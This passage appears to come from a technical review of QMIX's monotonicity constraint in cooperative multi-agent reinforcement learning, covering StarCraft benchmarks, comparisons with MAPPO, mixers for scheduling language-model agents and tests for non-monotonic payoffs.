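Tao and colleagues give two reasons why SMAC suits monotonic mixers. The first is the reward. In 3s_vs_5z, each of the five enemies has 150 points of health and shields, so the team can earn at most 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for victory before scaling. Damage makes up three quarters of that maximum. In a single step, a unit mostly affects the damage it deals itself. If it picks the wrong target, the team loses a little reward and can correct the mistake one step later. SMAC has no drop comparable to the one from 10 to −5 when one of two hunters hesitates.

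The second reason concerns concentrated fire, which does require agreement. Tao and colleagues illustrate it with invented values for two units facing three identical enemies, of which A is already wounded:

| | Other unit attacks A | attacks B | attacks C | doesn't attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.88 |
| **Attack B** | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.78 |
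| **Attack C** | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.78 |
| **Don't attack** | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.23 |

This payoff is non-monotonic, because attacking B is better than attacking A if the other unit attacks B. But A has the highest average payoff, so an agent that knows nothing about its teammate's choice still favors the action that leads to the best joint outcome. Even if both units settle on B, they lose only 0.2. By contrast, in predator-prey with a high penalty, the action needed for the best outcome has the worst average payoff.

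The constraint also allows the units to coordinate over time. A marine that sees which enemy a comrade has attacked can attack the same enemy one step later.

Böhmer and colleagues tested DCG on six SMAC maps. On almost all of them it performed about as well as VDN, although its pair payoffs had been decisive in predator-prey. They conclude that SMAC in all likelihood doesn't suffer from relative overgeneralisation. They had to simplify the pair payoffs for StarCraft, because DCG learned poorly with a table of 169 action pairs. But the same simplification had worked well in predator-prey, so it probably didn't hide a large benefit from the pair payoffs.

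A method's score on SMAC is weak evidence of whether it can handle non-monotonic payoffs.

### Newer battles and broader benchmarks

*SMACv2* addressed a different weakness in the original benchmark, where a policy given only the time step, with no observations, could still win some battles in many scenarios. The new version varies the units and their starting positions, so such a policy fails. QMIX generally did better there than MAPPO, a policy-gradient method, and needed less experience, though the ranking might change with more computation.

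The new battles test whether agents react to what they observe, but they use the old reward. Tao and colleagues therefore consider the payoffs in these battles nearly monotonic as well. In their experiments, the multi-round method earned slightly more reward than QMIX. Reward and win rate didn't always move together, so a small lead in either means little.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) tested nine algorithms on 25 tasks. QMIX and VDN matched or beat the others on most of them, but learned nothing in a warehouse where robots are rewarded only for completed deliveries. The methods that learn only from fresh experience were given ten times as many training steps to make up for their lower efficiency. *MARL Warehouse Robots* later found that QMIX needed far slower epsilon decay on such a task, so rare rewards and exploration seem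 to explain the failure, rather than the monotonicity constraint.

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tested algorithms on cooperative tasks less similar to StarCraft, including box pushing and cooking. Many algorithms with leading results on SMAC and Google Research Football did worse than standard baselines on these tasks. Rankings from StarCraft may therefore not hold on other cooperative tasks.

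### QMIX against MAPPO

MAPPO trains a team of agents with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far a policy can change in one update. It is an actor-critic method without a mixer, so it needs no monotonicity constraint.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares MAPPO and QMIX on 23 SMAC maps with at most 10 million training steps. One version of MAPPO had a median win rate of at least 84.4% on every map, but it was not uniformly reliable, since the standard deviation was 34 points on the map with the lowest median. One version of QMIX exceeded 90% on at least 15 maps but reached only 40% on another.

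Tuning could account for much of this difference. With the same budget of 10 million steps, the QMIX version tuned by Hu, Harding and colleagues had a median of at least 75% on each of the five hardest scenarios. Settings that help one implementation can also harm another. This version used targets that combine several steps of actual rewards, but Tao and colleagues abandoned such targets because they ruined performance on 5m_vs_6m and brought no measurable gain elsewhere.

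In Tao and colleagues' own SMAC comparison, from April 2026, MAPPO's win rate rose more slowly than the multi-round method's and usually ended lower. MAPPO also needed a different network and inputs for the 3s_vs_5z map. In predator-prey, MAPPO did poorly under high penalties, much like QMIX. Tao and colleagues attribute this to policies that no agent can improve by changing only its own action. For example, when neither hunter tries to catch the prey, a hunter that starts trying alone only incurs the penalty.

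Comparisons of QMIX with MAPPO can't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the two methods also differ in how they explore, which data they reuse and what they estimate. The comparisons do show that a team trained without the constraint can still fail on a non-monotonic task.

### Mixing the choices of language-model agents

Researchers now also use monotonic mixers to decide when language models should communicate. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a scheduler for three language-model agents with different roles. The language models stay fixed, and a final step combines their answers. In each round, an agent chooses one of six modes: send to everyone, send to selected partners, receive from everyone, receive from selected partners, work alone, or switch off. The team reward is the task score minus a penalty for the tokens the models consume.

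The mixer combines one utility per agent for the chosen mode:

Q_tot = b + β₁Q₁ + β₂Q₂ + β₃Q₃, with every β ≥ 0.

The coefficients depend on the overall state and on which agents are currently connected. The mixer is a weighted sum, so for given coefficients it is more restrictive than QMIX's. The agents are also less independent than marines in a battle, because each agent's utilities depend on the internal states of the others.

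Li and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks in coding, reasoning, question answering and mathematics, with three random seeds. With one language model, its average accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 71.8% for *Agent Q-Mix*, the earlier scheduler with a QMIX mixer. With another, it was 69.4%, compared with 63.2%. In three of the mathematics contests, scores move in steps of 3.3 points, about the size of the smaller average gain of 3.2 points.

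The researchers did not test the constraint. Their ablation replaces the new mixer with QMIX's, which is also monotonic, and no version allows negative weights. The ablation is doubtful even as a comparison of the two mixers. Its averages equal those of *Agent Q-Mix* to two decimal places with both language models, although *Agent Q-Mix* also chooses communication partners differently. If the researchers reused the accuracy of *Agent Q-Mix*, their baseline, for the ablation, then the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the mixer.

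A test would be worthwhile because the choices plausibly interact. A message passes from one agent to another if the first sends it or the second requests it. If both do, the second choice adds nothing, like a second shot at an enemy that one shot will kill. Sending also does little if the intended partner switches off in the same round.

### Signs that a task is non-monotonic

One can often tell from a task's rules whether the constraint will cause problems. The warning sign is an action that is rewarded only if a teammate does its part in the same time step, and is penalized otherwise. An example is lifting a heavy object together when an agent that tries alone drops it. If an agent can start and wait for the others to notice while losing little, the coordination happens over several steps and the constraint does not interfere.

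A simulator that can return to a saved state allows a direct test for non-monotonic payoffs. The tester chooses two actions for one agent and two for a teammate, tries all four combinations from the same state, and lets the team continue with the same policy each time. The payoff is non-monotonic if the first agent's better action changes when the teammate's action changes. Random outcomes can also produce this change, so each combination needs many repetitions.

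A reversal alone is no reason to give up QMIX, as the concentrated-fire example shows. The danger arises when the action needed for the best joint outcome also does worse on average than the alternatives while teammates are exploring. The same trials give these averages if the teammate's actions appear as often as they do during training.

Training curves can also hint that the constraint is the problem. The agents may stop using an important action early on, and the return may settle at what the team would earn by avoiding all risk, which is zero in predator-prey. Some runs may succeed while others fail completely, or the result may depend heavily on how fast epsilon falls. Rare rewards can cause all of these symptoms too. To check for this, one can retrain the team without the penalty for failed coordination. If QMIX then learns the task, the rewards were not too rare to find, and the penalty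 is the likely cause.
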